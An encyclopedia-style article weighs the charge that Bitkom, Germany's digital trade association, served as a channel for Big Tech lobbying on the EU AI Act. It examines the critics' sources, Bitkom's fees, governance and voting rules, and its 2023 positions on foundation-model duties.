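# Criticism of Bitkom's lobbying on the EU AI Act

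## Bitkom, its critics and what they allege

Bitkom is Germany's main digital trade association. Its more than two thousand members are mostly German companies, but they include Google, Microsoft and Meta. According to Lobbyregister's *Bitkom e.V* (2026), the association's own entry in the official German register of lobbyists, more than 100 internal committees draft its papers, which it sends to members and parliamentary groups of the Bundestag, to the Chancellery and to federal ministries. Bitkom also lobbies the EU institutions and keeps an office in Brussels. Its *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025) also lists studies, technical standardisation, campaigns and events among the association's tasks.

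Two transparency groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, have argued for years that Big Tech has too much say over EU digital law. Big Tech is the critics' name for the largest technology companies, usually Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. The groups argue that these companies also lobby through other organisations. Their joint study, *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021), described a web of trade associations, consultancies, law firms and think tanks that amplifies the companies' message. Applied to Bitkom, the argument is that the association promotes Big Tech's particular interests in the name of the whole German digital economy.

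Much of the critics' research concerns the technology industry as a whole, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence about Bitkom. Neither LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) nor Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) names Bitkom in its text. Nor does the online summary of Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a 2023 investigation of lobbying on the AI Act. Bank and colleagues do name Bitkom. They put its EU lobbying budget at €300,000 and count 11 lobbyists (4.25 full-time posts), the second-highest number among the trade associations they compared. These figures show the size of Bitkom's EU operation in 2021 but not whose interests it served.

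### The AI Act and general-purpose models

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they pose. Most would face few duties or none, and a handful of practices would be illegal. High-risk AI systems, meaning applications in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, would have to meet stricter requirements. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settled on their own changes. The three institutions then negotiated the final text behind closed doors, in a process called a trilogue. They reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted the law in 2024.

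A German association can matter for an EU law partly because of the Council's role. LobbyControl argues in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026*, that Germany, as Europe's largest economy, can advance, delay or block an EU measure, and that digital companies therefore start their lobbying in Berlin.

The sharpest conflict concerned models that have no single use. In the 2023 debate, people mostly called them foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The final Act uses the term general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A law that sorts AI by its use has trouble with them because the same model can write poems or rank job applicants. As Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out, such models need so much data and hardware that mainly American companies such as Google and Microsoft were building them. Duties on the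 model itself therefore fall on very few firms. Without those duties, more of the burden shifts to the far more numerous firms that build products on top of the models, such as hiring tools, and must answer for systems whose core they did not make.

Bitkom's members could therefore plausibly want different things on this question, though they don't divide neatly. A company that only uses models may still oppose strict rules for them because it fears higher prices or later releases, and Europe has its own model builders, such as the French company Mistral AI.

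In February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory judged that the lobbying had worked, since Parliament and Council had both put off the discussion of general-purpose AI. That judgment was premature, because the Act passed a year later does contain duties for providers of general-purpose models. The argument has since shifted to how those duties apply under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can comply, and the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital laws, including the AI Act.

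### Who the critics are

Corporate Europe Observatory describes itself as a research and campaign group that works to expose and challenge corporations' privileged access to EU policy making. It takes no money from companies or EU institutions. Its *Who we are* lists its foundation grants for 2024, including €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation, €129,570 from George Soros's Open Society network and €70,167 from Reset, a funder whose stated goal is to stop Big Tech companies from profiting off public harm. Individual supporters also donate.

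LobbyControl has existed since 2005 and depends far less on foundations. It took in €2.24 million in 2025, about 84 per cent of it from private donors and members and €230,000 from foundations. It also refuses company donations. Its annual report classes 58 per cent of spending as "campaigns", which covers research and publications as well as protest actions and guided tours of Berlin's lobbying district. A newer German critic is the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a non-profit led by its founder, Markus Beckedahl, that wants to limit the structural power of Big Tech in Germany. According to Lobbyregister's *Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie* (2026), it received most of its 2025 donations from the Demokratie-Stiftung Campact.

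All of these groups want a political result, and their reports usually end in demands. In 2023 the two older ones ran a petition for more open trilogues while they were publishing research on AI Act lobbying. Their campaigning is a reason to check how they interpret their numbers, but a weaker reason to doubt the numbers, which mostly come from public registers. The two older groups also run the database LobbyFacts together and write many of their studies jointly, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

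Bitkom presents itself as unusually open. In July 2025 it announced that it was the first large German business association to publish a comprehensive transparency report, and that the report went well beyond what the law required (Bitkom 2025). At the same time, it joined the Initiative Transparente Zivilgesellschaft, a voluntary disclosure scheme to which LobbyControl also belongs.

### Three claims inside the charge

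The channel charge contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Weight: Big Tech has unusual influence inside Bitkom. Membership fees, leadership seats and the procedure for approving position papers all bear on this.
- Positions: Bitkom's positions match those of Big Tech where the interests of other members differ.
- Effect: those positions changed the law.

The condition in the claim about positions matters because a small software firm and Google may both want less paperwork. If Bitkom then asks for less paperwork, its agreement with Google is not evidence that Google was in charge. Testing the claim properly requires an issue that divides the members and some evidence of what the members other than Google wanted.

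It is even harder to show that Bitkom's lobbying had an effect. Lawmakers hear the same request from many sides, so a change that Bitkom asked for may have had other causes. On the AI Act, the Commission has also faced pressure from the US administration, and its adviser Mario Draghi singled out the Act in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness.

One claim can be true while the others are false. For example, Big Tech companies might hold many seats in Bitkom and still lose an internal argument. Bitkom might also take Google's side because most of its members agree with Google.

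The critics' clearest example of a channel for Big Tech lobbying is another group, Allied for Startups. It speaks in the name of young companies, but Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple were among its funders when Bank and colleagues examined it. It argued for moderate platform rules, much as the large platforms did, and a leaked Google strategy paper mentioned its work. The case shows that the practice exists, but it doesn't establish whether Bitkom works the same way, since Bitkom openly has Big Tech companies as members and does not claim to speak only for small firms.

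An Amazon spokesperson told The Brussels Times in 2025 that the company works with trade associations and think tanks and also talks to EU officials directly. In the same article, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the Brussels association DIGITALEUROPE, attributed its growth to the digitalisation of manufacturing, defence, healthcare and other industries. By this account, a digital association's positions reflect a broad economy, which is roughly the opposite of the charge that such associations serve as a channel for particular companies' lobbying.

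### What the critics' sources can show

The EU Transparency Register is a voluntary public register in which lobbying organisations declare their own budgets and staff numbers. Budgets are given in bands, such as €300,000 to €399,999, and the declared amounts can be too high or too low. In 2025 the two groups complained about suspicious entries, and corrections worth €47.7 million across all industries followed. Additions made up only €2.45 million of that sum, although LobbyControl stresses the companies that had declared too little. The rest were reductions (€23.1 million) and entries that disappeared from the register (€22.2 million). As precautions, the groups use the bottom of each band, and in 2026 they excluded 16 entries with implausibly high budgets. The register can show what Bitkom declares for its EU lobbying, but not who inside the association decides what to lobby for.

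The German Lobby Register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government. It is more useful for the claim about positions because it also publishes the papers that lobbyists submit, with dates and recipients. On 24 March 2024, Bitkom sent a 12-page paper on Germany's law for implementing the AI Act to the Chancellery and the ministries for justice, digital affairs and the economy. In its register entry, Bitkom asks for an innovation-friendly law that avoids overlap with existing sector rules and does not use the available options for intervening in the market. These documents state Bitkom's position in its own words, but they do not show which members pushed for a sentence and which objected.

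The Commission publishes records of the meetings that commissioners, their cabinets and its directors-general hold with lobbyists, and these records can be used to measure access. For the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on online platforms, Bank and colleagues counted 271 such meetings. Companies and their associations had 202 of them, and NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions had 52. The critics made similar counts for the AI Act in 2023. These counts leave out meetings with officials below the top level, and each entry gives at most the meeting's topic.

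Freedom-of-information requests can fill some of that gap by revealing emails, minutes and position papers. This is how Bank and colleagues obtained a paper by AFEP, an association of large French companies, on a competition tool that the Commission was planning. Such documents are the best evidence of who asked for what, and when. If a lobbyist's request comes before a matching change in a draft, that supports the claim that the lobbying had an effect but does not prove it.

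Filomena Chirico and Werner Stengg, the two cabinet members who together held 158 of the 271 meetings, told the researchers in interviews that they made an extra effort to include civil society, for instance by double-checking the positions of consumer organisations. Their account makes it harder to infer influence from the number of meetings, although one would expect officials to say this.

### The spending totals

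The critics' most widely quoted numbers are their totals for the digital sector's EU lobbying. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, reports €97 million a year in the 2021 study, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of 55.6 per cent in four years. A fourth number, €73 million, followed in June 2026, but it measures something else and does not show that spending fell.

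| Analysis | Who is counted | Number of actors | Declared annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | digital sector | 612 | €97 million |
| September 2023 | digital sector | 651 | €113 million |
| October 2025 | digital sector | 733 | €151 million |
| June 2026 | only technology actors that declare €1 million or more | 23 | €73 million |

The 2026 study excludes organisations that spend less than €1 million, so its figures should be compared with those for organisations above the same threshold in 2020. The technology sector's total for that group was then about €46 million, and it has since risen by 57.8 per cent. Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, reports that large technology companies spent €73 million "in 2026" and does not mention the threshold. The year is also wrong, because the register lists each organisation's budget for the most recent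 year it has declared.

The cut-off also changes how technology compares with other industries. In 2025 the groups reported that the ten largest digital spenders paid out three times as much as the ten largest in finance. In the 2026 ranking, which counts everyone above €1 million, the gap is small, with €73 million for digital and €66.75 million for finance.

Roughly three quarters of the recent growth in the tech sector's spending on Brussels lobbying came from outside the ten largest spenders. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, the top ten increased their spending from €40 million to €49 million between 2023 and 2025. Spending across the whole sector rose by €38 million over the same period. Part of the increase reflects a larger number of organisations in the count, which reached 733 by 2025 according to TechCentral.ie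 (2025) and included newcomers to Brussels such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The €300,000 Bitkom declared for the 2021 study equals about 0.3 per cent of that year's total. The totals miss much of a national association's work because, as Bank and colleagues note, EU register data often leave out lobbying of member state governments on EU laws.

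## Who belongs to Bitkom, who pays and who decides

Neither Bitkom nor its critics dispute that Google, Microsoft and Meta are members. They disagree over whether these companies have more influence in the association than its other members. The critics point to the large number of organisations the companies have joined, while Bitkom cites its membership figures and voting rules.

### One company in many associations

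In Berlin, Meta lobbies in its own name as well as through associations. According to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), its German subsidiary has been listed in the German Lobby Register since February 2022. If a ministry receives similar papers from Meta, Bitkom and a few other associations, officials may think that several independent groups agree, even though Meta contributed to all of them.

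In 2026 the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie published a map of such connections, based on the German Lobby Register, where lobbyists disclose their memberships. *Lobby Map*, a post by Peter on the blog of the cloud company ayedo, cites the map's counts of 50 memberships for Microsoft and 28 for Google. Peter concludes that Big Tech has a direct or indirect voice almost everywhere in Berlin where people discuss AI regulation, cloud infrastructure or data protection.

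The counts support a weaker claim. Microsoft is present in 50 organisations, but a membership can mean a seat on the board or little more than a newsletter subscription. Peter also gives no figure for a large German company such as SAP or Deutsche Telekom, so it is unclear whether 50 is unusual for a company of Microsoft's size. On the other hand, the map leaves out informal networks, closed meetings, law firms and product deals with public authorities, as its makers acknowledge, so it may understate the companies' reach.

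For Brussels, LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20* uses the EU Transparency Register to list 236 affiliations of the top 20 companies. Bitkom is on the list, as are other German associations such as eco for the internet industry, ZVEI for electrical and digital manufacturers, and the national start-up association. The total is somewhat too high because the list counts some bodies twice, including the cloud association CISPE. More importantly, the list does not show which companies are affiliated with which organisations, so it shows only that at least one of the 20 has declared a link to Bitkom.

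Bitkom belongs to the Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie (BDI), the umbrella federation of German industry. Most full members of Bitkom pay a levy to finance that membership, whether or not they have any say in the BDI. Bitkom's *Gewinn- und Verlustrechnung vom 01.01.2025 bis 31.12.2025*, its income statement, puts the levies at €3.09 million for 2025.

The largest companies hardly need Bitkom to get a meeting. In a briefing on Big Tech, LobbyControl counted 659 meetings between the ten largest digital companies and high-level officials of Ursula von der Leyen's Commission from December 2019 onwards. An association can add the standing of a national industry body. Bitkom's *Germany's Digital Association* quotes Stefanie Valdés-Scott, a policy head at the American software company Adobe, who values that "our positions are heard far beyond the digital industry". A public affairs manager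 at the German supermarket group REWE likewise praises the chance to help shape regulation, so this benefit isn't limited to American members.

### Bitkom's reply

Bitkom defends itself most fully in its transparency report of July 2025. The defence is general, and neither the press release announcing the report nor the report's chapters on structure, membership and finances name any critic.

At the end of 2024, Bitkom had 2,286 member companies. Of these, 82.7 per cent (about 1,890) had their headquarters in Germany, 8.1 per cent in the rest of Europe, 6.3 per cent (about 144) in the United States and 0.4 per cent in China. According to Bitkom's *About us*, the membership has since grown to more than 2,300 and includes half of the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's leading share index.

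Two rules also support Bitkom's defence. Each full member has one vote in the general assembly, Bitkom's highest body, regardless of its size or the fee it pays. Bitkom also commits to "competitive neutrality", by which it means representing the common interests of the German digital economy rather than those of individual companies.

American companies make up about one in sixteen members, so they cannot outvote the rest of the general assembly. But the membership percentages show less than Bitkom suggests, because they count Microsoft and a start-up with five employees equally. A company's headquarters is also only a rough guide to what it wants from a law. For example, a German firm that resells Microsoft's cloud services may want the same rules as Microsoft.

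Bitkom's fee rules allow several companies from one corporate group to be members and pay a single combined fee. Since votes belong to members, a group with three member companies might have three votes, unless Bitkom's statutes prevent it. German groups could benefit from this as much as American ones.

### Where the money comes from

Membership fees brought in €15.6 million in 2024, and the 100 largest payers covered just under half of that. Rounding their share to half gives an average of about €78,000 each, roughly 22 times the average of about €3,600 for the other 2,186 members.

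Bitkom cites the spread of its fees as evidence that it does not depend on any single company. The 100 top payers contribute an average of €78,000 each, or 0.5 per cent of fee income, so losing one would do little damage. But Bitkom would find it much harder to ignore a demand that all 100 shared.

These figures do not show what share of the fees comes from the United States, because Bitkom does not name the payers. US companies would provide about half of the fees if all 100 were American, but only a small part if none were. The figures are evidence that Bitkom's funding is concentrated among large companies, but they do not show how many of those companies are Big Tech.

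Bitkom's *Beitragsordnung* (2025), which sets the fees from 2026, shows how the gap arises. Bitkom bases each member's fee on its turnover, or on its number of employees multiplied by €420,000 if that is lower. The first €2 million costs a flat €2,000. Above that, the rate starts at 0.05 per cent and falls in steps to 0.001 per cent for everything over €1.4 billion. Large companies therefore pay far more in euros than small ones, but far less in proportion to their size.

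| Turnover used for the fee | Annual fee from 2026 | Fee as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €2,000 | 0.1% |
| €10 million | €5,500 | 0.055% |
| €100 million | €28,500 | 0.029% |
| €1 billion | €128,500 | 0.013% |
| €10 billion | €234,500 | 0.002% |

Even the fee in the last row is only about 1.5 per cent of the €15.8 million that Bitkom collected in 2025, so no company paying only what the scale requires contributes a dominant share of the budget. However, the executive board can grant exceptions in special cases, and the rules refer to members that pay more than the scale requires.

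The fee scale is based on the turnover and staff of the member company, which for a foreign group may be only a small German subsidiary. Bitkom has therefore introduced a minimum fee for what it calls "global players". A group with worldwide turnover of €50 billion or more must pay at least €50,000 in total, and a group with €100 billion or more must pay at least €100,000. Bitkom is phasing in these minimums until 2029.

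A German subsidiary with 100 employees whose parent group has a turnover of more than €100 billion would pay at most €15,600 under the ordinary scale. In 2026 Bitkom adds a quarter of the difference between that sum and €100,000, which brings the fee to €36,700. The fee reaches €100,000 by 2029.

This minimum has an effect only if some of the largest groups would otherwise pay less, so it would be a mistake to assume that Google or Meta was among the 100 largest payers in 2024. From 2029, Google, Microsoft and Meta will together pay at least €300,000, equivalent to about 1.9 per cent of Bitkom's fee income in 2025. That is much less than the five Big Tech companies declared for lobbying at federal level in 2024, which was more than €7 million according to Peter.

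The general assembly decides on Bitkom's fee rules, and every full member has one vote there. The new minimum charges the largest groups more, which one would not expect from an association they control, even if it could be read as a sign that Bitkom is becoming more dependent on them.

Bitkom's wholly owned subsidiary, Bitkom Servicegesellschaft, runs the association's big conferences, training courses and consulting. The fee figures do not include anything members pay the subsidiary as event partners or customers.

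### How Bitkom agrees on a position

Bitkom's positions start in its committees, most of which are working groups on particular subjects. Every member may send representatives. A steering committee sits above several related working groups and consists of their chairs and up to two deputies from each group.

The general assembly elects a main board of up to 100 people, who must hold top posts in their companies, and the board can itself add up to 40 more. The main board elects a presidium of up to 16 members. The presidium sets up and dissolves working groups, admits new members, and appoints and dismisses the association's management.

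Committees are supposed to agree by consensus. When they cannot, they vote, and the outcome depends on how many of the participating members object:

- If fewer than 10 per cent object, the proposal passes and Bitkom does not mention the minority view.
- If between 10 and 33 per cent object, the proposal passes and a footnote records that there was another view.
- If more than 33 per cent object, the proposal fails. The presidium can then make the final decision if someone refers the matter to it.

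If 40 companies voted on a paper and three opposed it, the published text would not mention their opposition. Four to thirteen opponents would get a footnote, and fourteen could stop the paper. The rule counts only the companies that take part, so those fourteen would be enough even though they make up about 0.6 per cent of all members.

This only partly answers the charge against Bitkom. Big Tech companies cannot push a position through by themselves, because they need roughly two thirds of the participants on their side. But about a third of a working group could stop Bitkom from supporting a strict duty for large technology companies, even if the majority wanted it. Small companies can also block positions if enough of them take part.

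### Who sits at the top

The presidium matters most when a working group is deadlocked. Bitkom lists 15 presidium members in the 2025 report. The president was Ralf Wintergerst, head of the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient, and the four vice-presidents came from GFT Technologies, Telefónica Deutschland, Deutsche Telekom and Accenture. The other ten came from Aleph Alpha (a German AI company), Techem, Microsoft Deutschland, Samsung, Nokia, Communardo, Bosch, SAP, Flix and Billie.

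That list predates the election of 24 June 2025, so some names may have changed. Wintergerst was still president on 7 July 2026, when he presented the industry forecast *Halbjahres-Konjunktur in der Bitkom-Branche 2026*.

Ten of the 15 worked for companies based in Germany and five for subsidiaries of foreign groups. Agnes Heftberger of Microsoft was the only one from a Big Tech company; Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple had no seat. One seat in 15 is close to the American share of the membership, but it gives Microsoft a voice in the body that can settle internal disputes, which almost all other members lack.

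As with the fees, the clearer tilt is towards large companies. SAP, Bosch, Deutsche Telekom, Samsung, Nokia and Microsoft are all very large, while Communardo and the start-up Billie are among the few small ones. Bitkom says the presidium should reflect the variety of its membership. It reflects the range of sectors fairly well, but not the range of company sizes, since more than 1,300 of the members are small and medium-sized firms.

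### What equal votes can and cannot prevent

Equal votes stop a company from buying a decision with a higher fee. They also limit what it gains by sending more people, because voting rights belong to the member and not to each employee who attends. If Google sends five people to a working group and a software firm from Dresden sends one, each should still have one vote.

But before the vote, someone has to read the legislation, write the draft and attend the meetings. Bitkom reports that about 17,000 experts from member companies are active in its work, or more than seven per member on average. A firm with ten employees can't spare that many. A company with its own policy department can follow many working groups at once, suggest wording early and offer candidates for chair. Chairs also sit on the steering committees, so companies that can spare more staff can gain more formal positions without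 breaking the voting rules.

Many small members may also skip a vote because the subject seems remote or because they trust others to handle it. The thresholds count only participants, so those who do take part gain weight. About 144 of the 2,286 members are American companies, which could in principle make up a third or more of a working group on a subject that matters mainly to them.

Bitkom holds its votes openly for transparency, so members can see how the others vote. A small firm that depends on Microsoft's cloud or Google's advertising system might therefore hesitate to oppose its supplier. There is no evidence that this has happened at Bitkom, but a secret ballot would remove the concern.

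Attendance lists could largely show whether large American companies dominate the working groups on AI. The transparency report gives the total number of experts but does not break it down by company. Outsiders have only the footnotes in Bitkom's papers to go on. A footnote recording dissent on a disputed question means that at least a tenth of the participating members objected. If there is no such footnote, the participants may have agreed, or fewer than a tenth may have objected, and the paper does not show how many smaller members took part.

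## The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The 2023 negotiations on foundation models were related to an issue that divided Bitkom's members. Strict duties for model makers could have benefited small firms that build products on Google's or Microsoft's models, because these firms would have learned more about the technology they depend on.

### From Parliament's duties to the deadlock

The Council's text of late 2022 extended the requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems but left the details for the Commission to work out later. Providers could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions.

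Parliament went much further in June 2023. A new Article 28b placed duties on every provider of a foundation model, whatever its customers did with the model, and made no exception for open-source models. A provider would have to:

- assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- look for bias in the training data, and evaluate the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life
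- record and reduce its energy use
- give documentation and instructions to companies that build on the model, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or sound, would also have to prevent illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

In October the negotiators discussed sorting foundation models into tiers. All providers would have to show how they complied with copyright law, and independent auditors would also regularly check a top tier of "very capable" models. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, expected about ten providers to fall into that tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

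The talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy rejected stricter rules for foundation models, as Bareis (2023) recounts in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*. The three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarises their argument that the risks come from applying AI and not from the technology itself. The codes would at first carry no sanctions, according to a Euractiv report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. Bareis objected that the plan would move the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use their models.

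### The critics' two studies

The critics' main study of this dispute is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 during the deadlock. It combines two counts of lobby meetings with company papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government through freedom-of-information requests. For the Parliament count, the group took meeting records that Parltrack, a parliamentary data project, had collected on 12 October, selected the meetings whose title or related file mentioned AI, and sorted the lobbyists by type.

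| Meetings on AI in 2023 | Total | With industry and trade associations |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by members of Parliament | 277 | 185 (67%) |
| Held by senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 (87%) |

Twelve of the other 13 Commission meetings were with civil society, and one was with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets.

The imbalance is large, but the figures are weaker evidence about lobbying on foundation models than they seem. Members of Parliament held 225 of the 277 meetings before the vote in June, so that count mostly covers lobbying on Parliament's own position rather than the later dispute over tiers. Most members also did not have to report their meetings. The Commission figure changed as well, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share at 78 per cent for the whole of 2023.

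"Industry" also covers more than Big Tech. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in February 2023 that members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI up to mid-January, 56 per cent of them with industry and trade associations. Google had the most, with 28, and Microsoft had 14, but Siemens had 12 and Bosch nine, about as many as Meta's ten.

Corporate Europe Observatory does not name Bitkom in *Byte by byte* or in the full text of the February report, where it describes other associations, including BSA, DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope and Allied for Startups, as allies or channels of Big Tech. Some of the meetings it counted may have been with Bitkom, but the published totals do not show this.

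The February report contains one useful piece of evidence about small firms. In September 2022 BSA, a software association that Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter against rules for general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who headed the European Digital SME Alliance, said that Big Tech had asked some small companies in the alliance's network to sign. The alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for them.

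### Bitkom's demands beside those of Google, Microsoft and Meta

Bitkom set out its position in three papers in 2023. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, dated 13 July, covers the whole law in 27 pages. *Position on the AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on General Purpose AI* followed in October, and *Position on the AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* in November.

Bitkom's central argument is that a model maker cannot assess risks without knowing what a customer will use the model for. It gives the example of one model used both to detect skin cancer, where skin colour matters a great deal, and to sort job applications, where it must play no role. The example works well for risks that depend on the use, but less well for weak cybersecurity or a tendency to produce illegal content, which a developer can test for before any customer is involved.

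The table compares Bitkom's demands with the extracts from company papers quoted in *Byte by byte*. Corporate Europe Observatory chose those extracts to support its case, so they may leave out duties that the companies accepted.

| Question | Google, Microsoft and Meta | Bitkom |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the duties? | Google: only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft: only the most capable models | Rules for applications, not models; model makers supply documentation |
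| A stricter top tier? | Google: no. Microsoft: yes, with no duties for weaker models | No |
| Independent review? | Microsoft: delete references to independent experts | No specific demand, but delete the duties to monitor risks and evaluate models |
| Summary of copyrighted training data? | All three against | Against; a report on opt-outs instead |
| Environmental duties? | Google and Meta object. Microsoft: focus on energy efficiency | Against |
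| Models that stay in-house? | Microsoft: exempt models not placed on the market | Exempt models used only internally |

Bitkom's positions overlapped broadly with those of Google and Microsoft. Bitkom did not mention independent review, but Parliament had named independent experts as one way to assess risks and evaluate models, so deleting those duties would have removed the experts' role too. Google and Microsoft wanted to limit transparency duties to images, audio and video or to deepfakes, which would have exempted text from chatbots, but Bitkom did not ask for this in its proposals on foundation models.

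In July Bitkom also defended the companies that use models, writing that the burden must not shift to deployers that lack the necessary data. It wanted model developers to provide documentation, instructions and a quality management system, but by October it no longer asked for the quality management system. In both papers it also wanted companies to be able to divide responsibilities by contract. It repeated this demand in *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotations* (2023), a joint letter with the French digital association Numeum. Freedom of contract favours the side that can dictate the terms, which a small software firm can rarely do when it negotiates with Google.

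Bitkom rejected the copyright summary but proposed an alternative. EU law lets companies analyse online works to train AI unless the rightholders opt out in machine-readable form, for example through a file listing the pages that web crawlers should avoid. Bitkom proposed that each provider publish a report on how it respects these opt-outs, with an exception for trade secrets. The report would describe a provider's procedures, but a publisher would not learn much from it about which works the provider had used. Bitkom's own members include companies that create content, and some of them might have preferred the summary.

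None of the three papers has a footnote recording a minority view. If Bitkom's current voting rules already applied in 2023, the lack of one means that fewer than a tenth of the participating members objected. That makes widespread unrecorded opposition unlikely among the small firms that took part.

One passage in the July paper is stronger evidence of authorship than any match between positions. Bitkom argued there that the AI Act would duplicate risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, and wrote that this "applies to our AI-powered recommender systems and content moderation tools". An association has no such tools, and the assessments apply to very large online platforms, so the sentence looks like lightly edited text from a member that runs one. Bitkom also opposed classifying those platforms' recommender systems as high-risk, a question that directly concerned very few of its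 members. The passage doesn't identify the company, and it concerns platforms rather than foundation models.

### The joint statement and the open letter

Bitkom's chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, signed DIGITALEUROPE's joint statement of 23 November 2023, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, on Bitkom's behalf. The statement carries 33 signatures, most of them from national associations. The signatories supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency and argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". DIGITALEUROPE's members include Google and Apple as well as Airbus, Ericsson and SAP, according to The Hindu's *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models*.

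The signatories also warned that a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single AI product. That figure comes from a study done for the Commission's original impact assessment, before Parliament added duties for foundation models. It therefore shows why a small firm might want a lighter AI Act, but not why it would want lighter duties for its model supplier.

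Four days later, six other associations, including BSA and the German internet association eco, published a similar appeal, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). Bitkom did not sign it, but the two texts share a nearly identical passage on copyright, including the phrase "the text and data mining exemption and corresponding opt-out for rightsholders". The associations evidently copied from each other or from a common draft. This is evidence that the lobby groups coordinated, but it does not show who wrote the passage or whether Bitkom helped draft it.

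The companies' open letter of June 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*, has a more European list of signatories. Achim Berg signed as former president of Bitkom. Ralf Wintergerst, who was Bitkom's president by October, signed as head of Giesecke+Devrient. Other signatories came from Siemens, Deutsche Telekom, Renault, Heineken and Mistral AI. The only one from the five Big Tech companies was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Berg's and Wintergerst's signatures did not commit Bitkom, but the association cited the letter in its July paper as support for having no specific requirements for foundation models.

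Bitkom's summary left out that the signatories called for a duty of care in developing models and for safety tests before release, and wrote that these requirements "must be enforced". They did want the law to contain only broad principles, with an expert body to apply them.

### Other reasons to oppose the duties

Bitkom also had reasons for these demands that did not depend on Big Tech. Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, which held a seat in Bitkom's presidium in 2025. Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's 2024 article. In papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. Bitkom and the German government took the same position.

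Other German business groups had similar objections:

- The German AI Association (2023) accepted transparency and data rules for foundation models in July, provided they were proportionate to the risk. In November the German AI Association sided with the three governments and called a system with several tiers impractical and inflexible.
- The industry federation BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF wrote to the negotiators against two-tier rules, as Table.Media reported on 17 November.
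- DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, wanted a middle course that neither freed model developers from all responsibility nor overregulated them.

Even companies that only use models could have reasons to object, such as a fear of higher prices. But DIHK, a German business association that speaks for a broad membership, still wanted model developers to carry some duties.

The proposed tiers offer the best test because they would have treated Big Tech and most German firms differently. Only about ten providers would have been in the top tier, so almost every Bitkom member would have escaped the strictest duties. Bitkom could have accepted that tier and asked for relief for everyone else, roughly as Microsoft did on 13 October. Instead, in Bitkom's press release of 23 November, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Wintergerst called tiered regulation an "Irrweg" (a wrong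 turn), arguing that a model's size does not measure its risk. He backed the three governments' plan for self-regulation.

This put Bitkom closer to Google than to Microsoft. It somewhat supports the charge that Bitkom acted as a channel for Big Tech, since Google had far more to lose from a top tier than an ordinary German software company. But Google and Microsoft disagreed, which does not fit the idea that Bitkom simply passed on a single Big Tech position. An ambitious German developer might also have opposed the top tier, since it would have hoped to reach that tier one day.

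The critics' explanation of the governments' resistance also changed. In its December 2023 appeal, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the resistance to intense lobbying by Big Tech. By March 2024 it held that Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales" through their access to the French and German governments. It also pointed to Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral, announced in February 2024, and cited the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who had observed that Big Tech's lobbying eased off towards the end because Mistral was doing the lobbying. If that is right, start-ups had the decisive influence through their direct access to ministers, and they did not need Bitkom for it.

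### What the final Act kept

The December 2023 deal did not follow the three governments' plan. The final Act puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs, publish a summary of the content they used for training, write technical documentation, and inform the companies that build on their models. Sohn (2024) of Aleph Alpha later presented this last duty to customers as "downstream information". Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The main criterion for this group is the computing power used in training, and Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 met it at that point.

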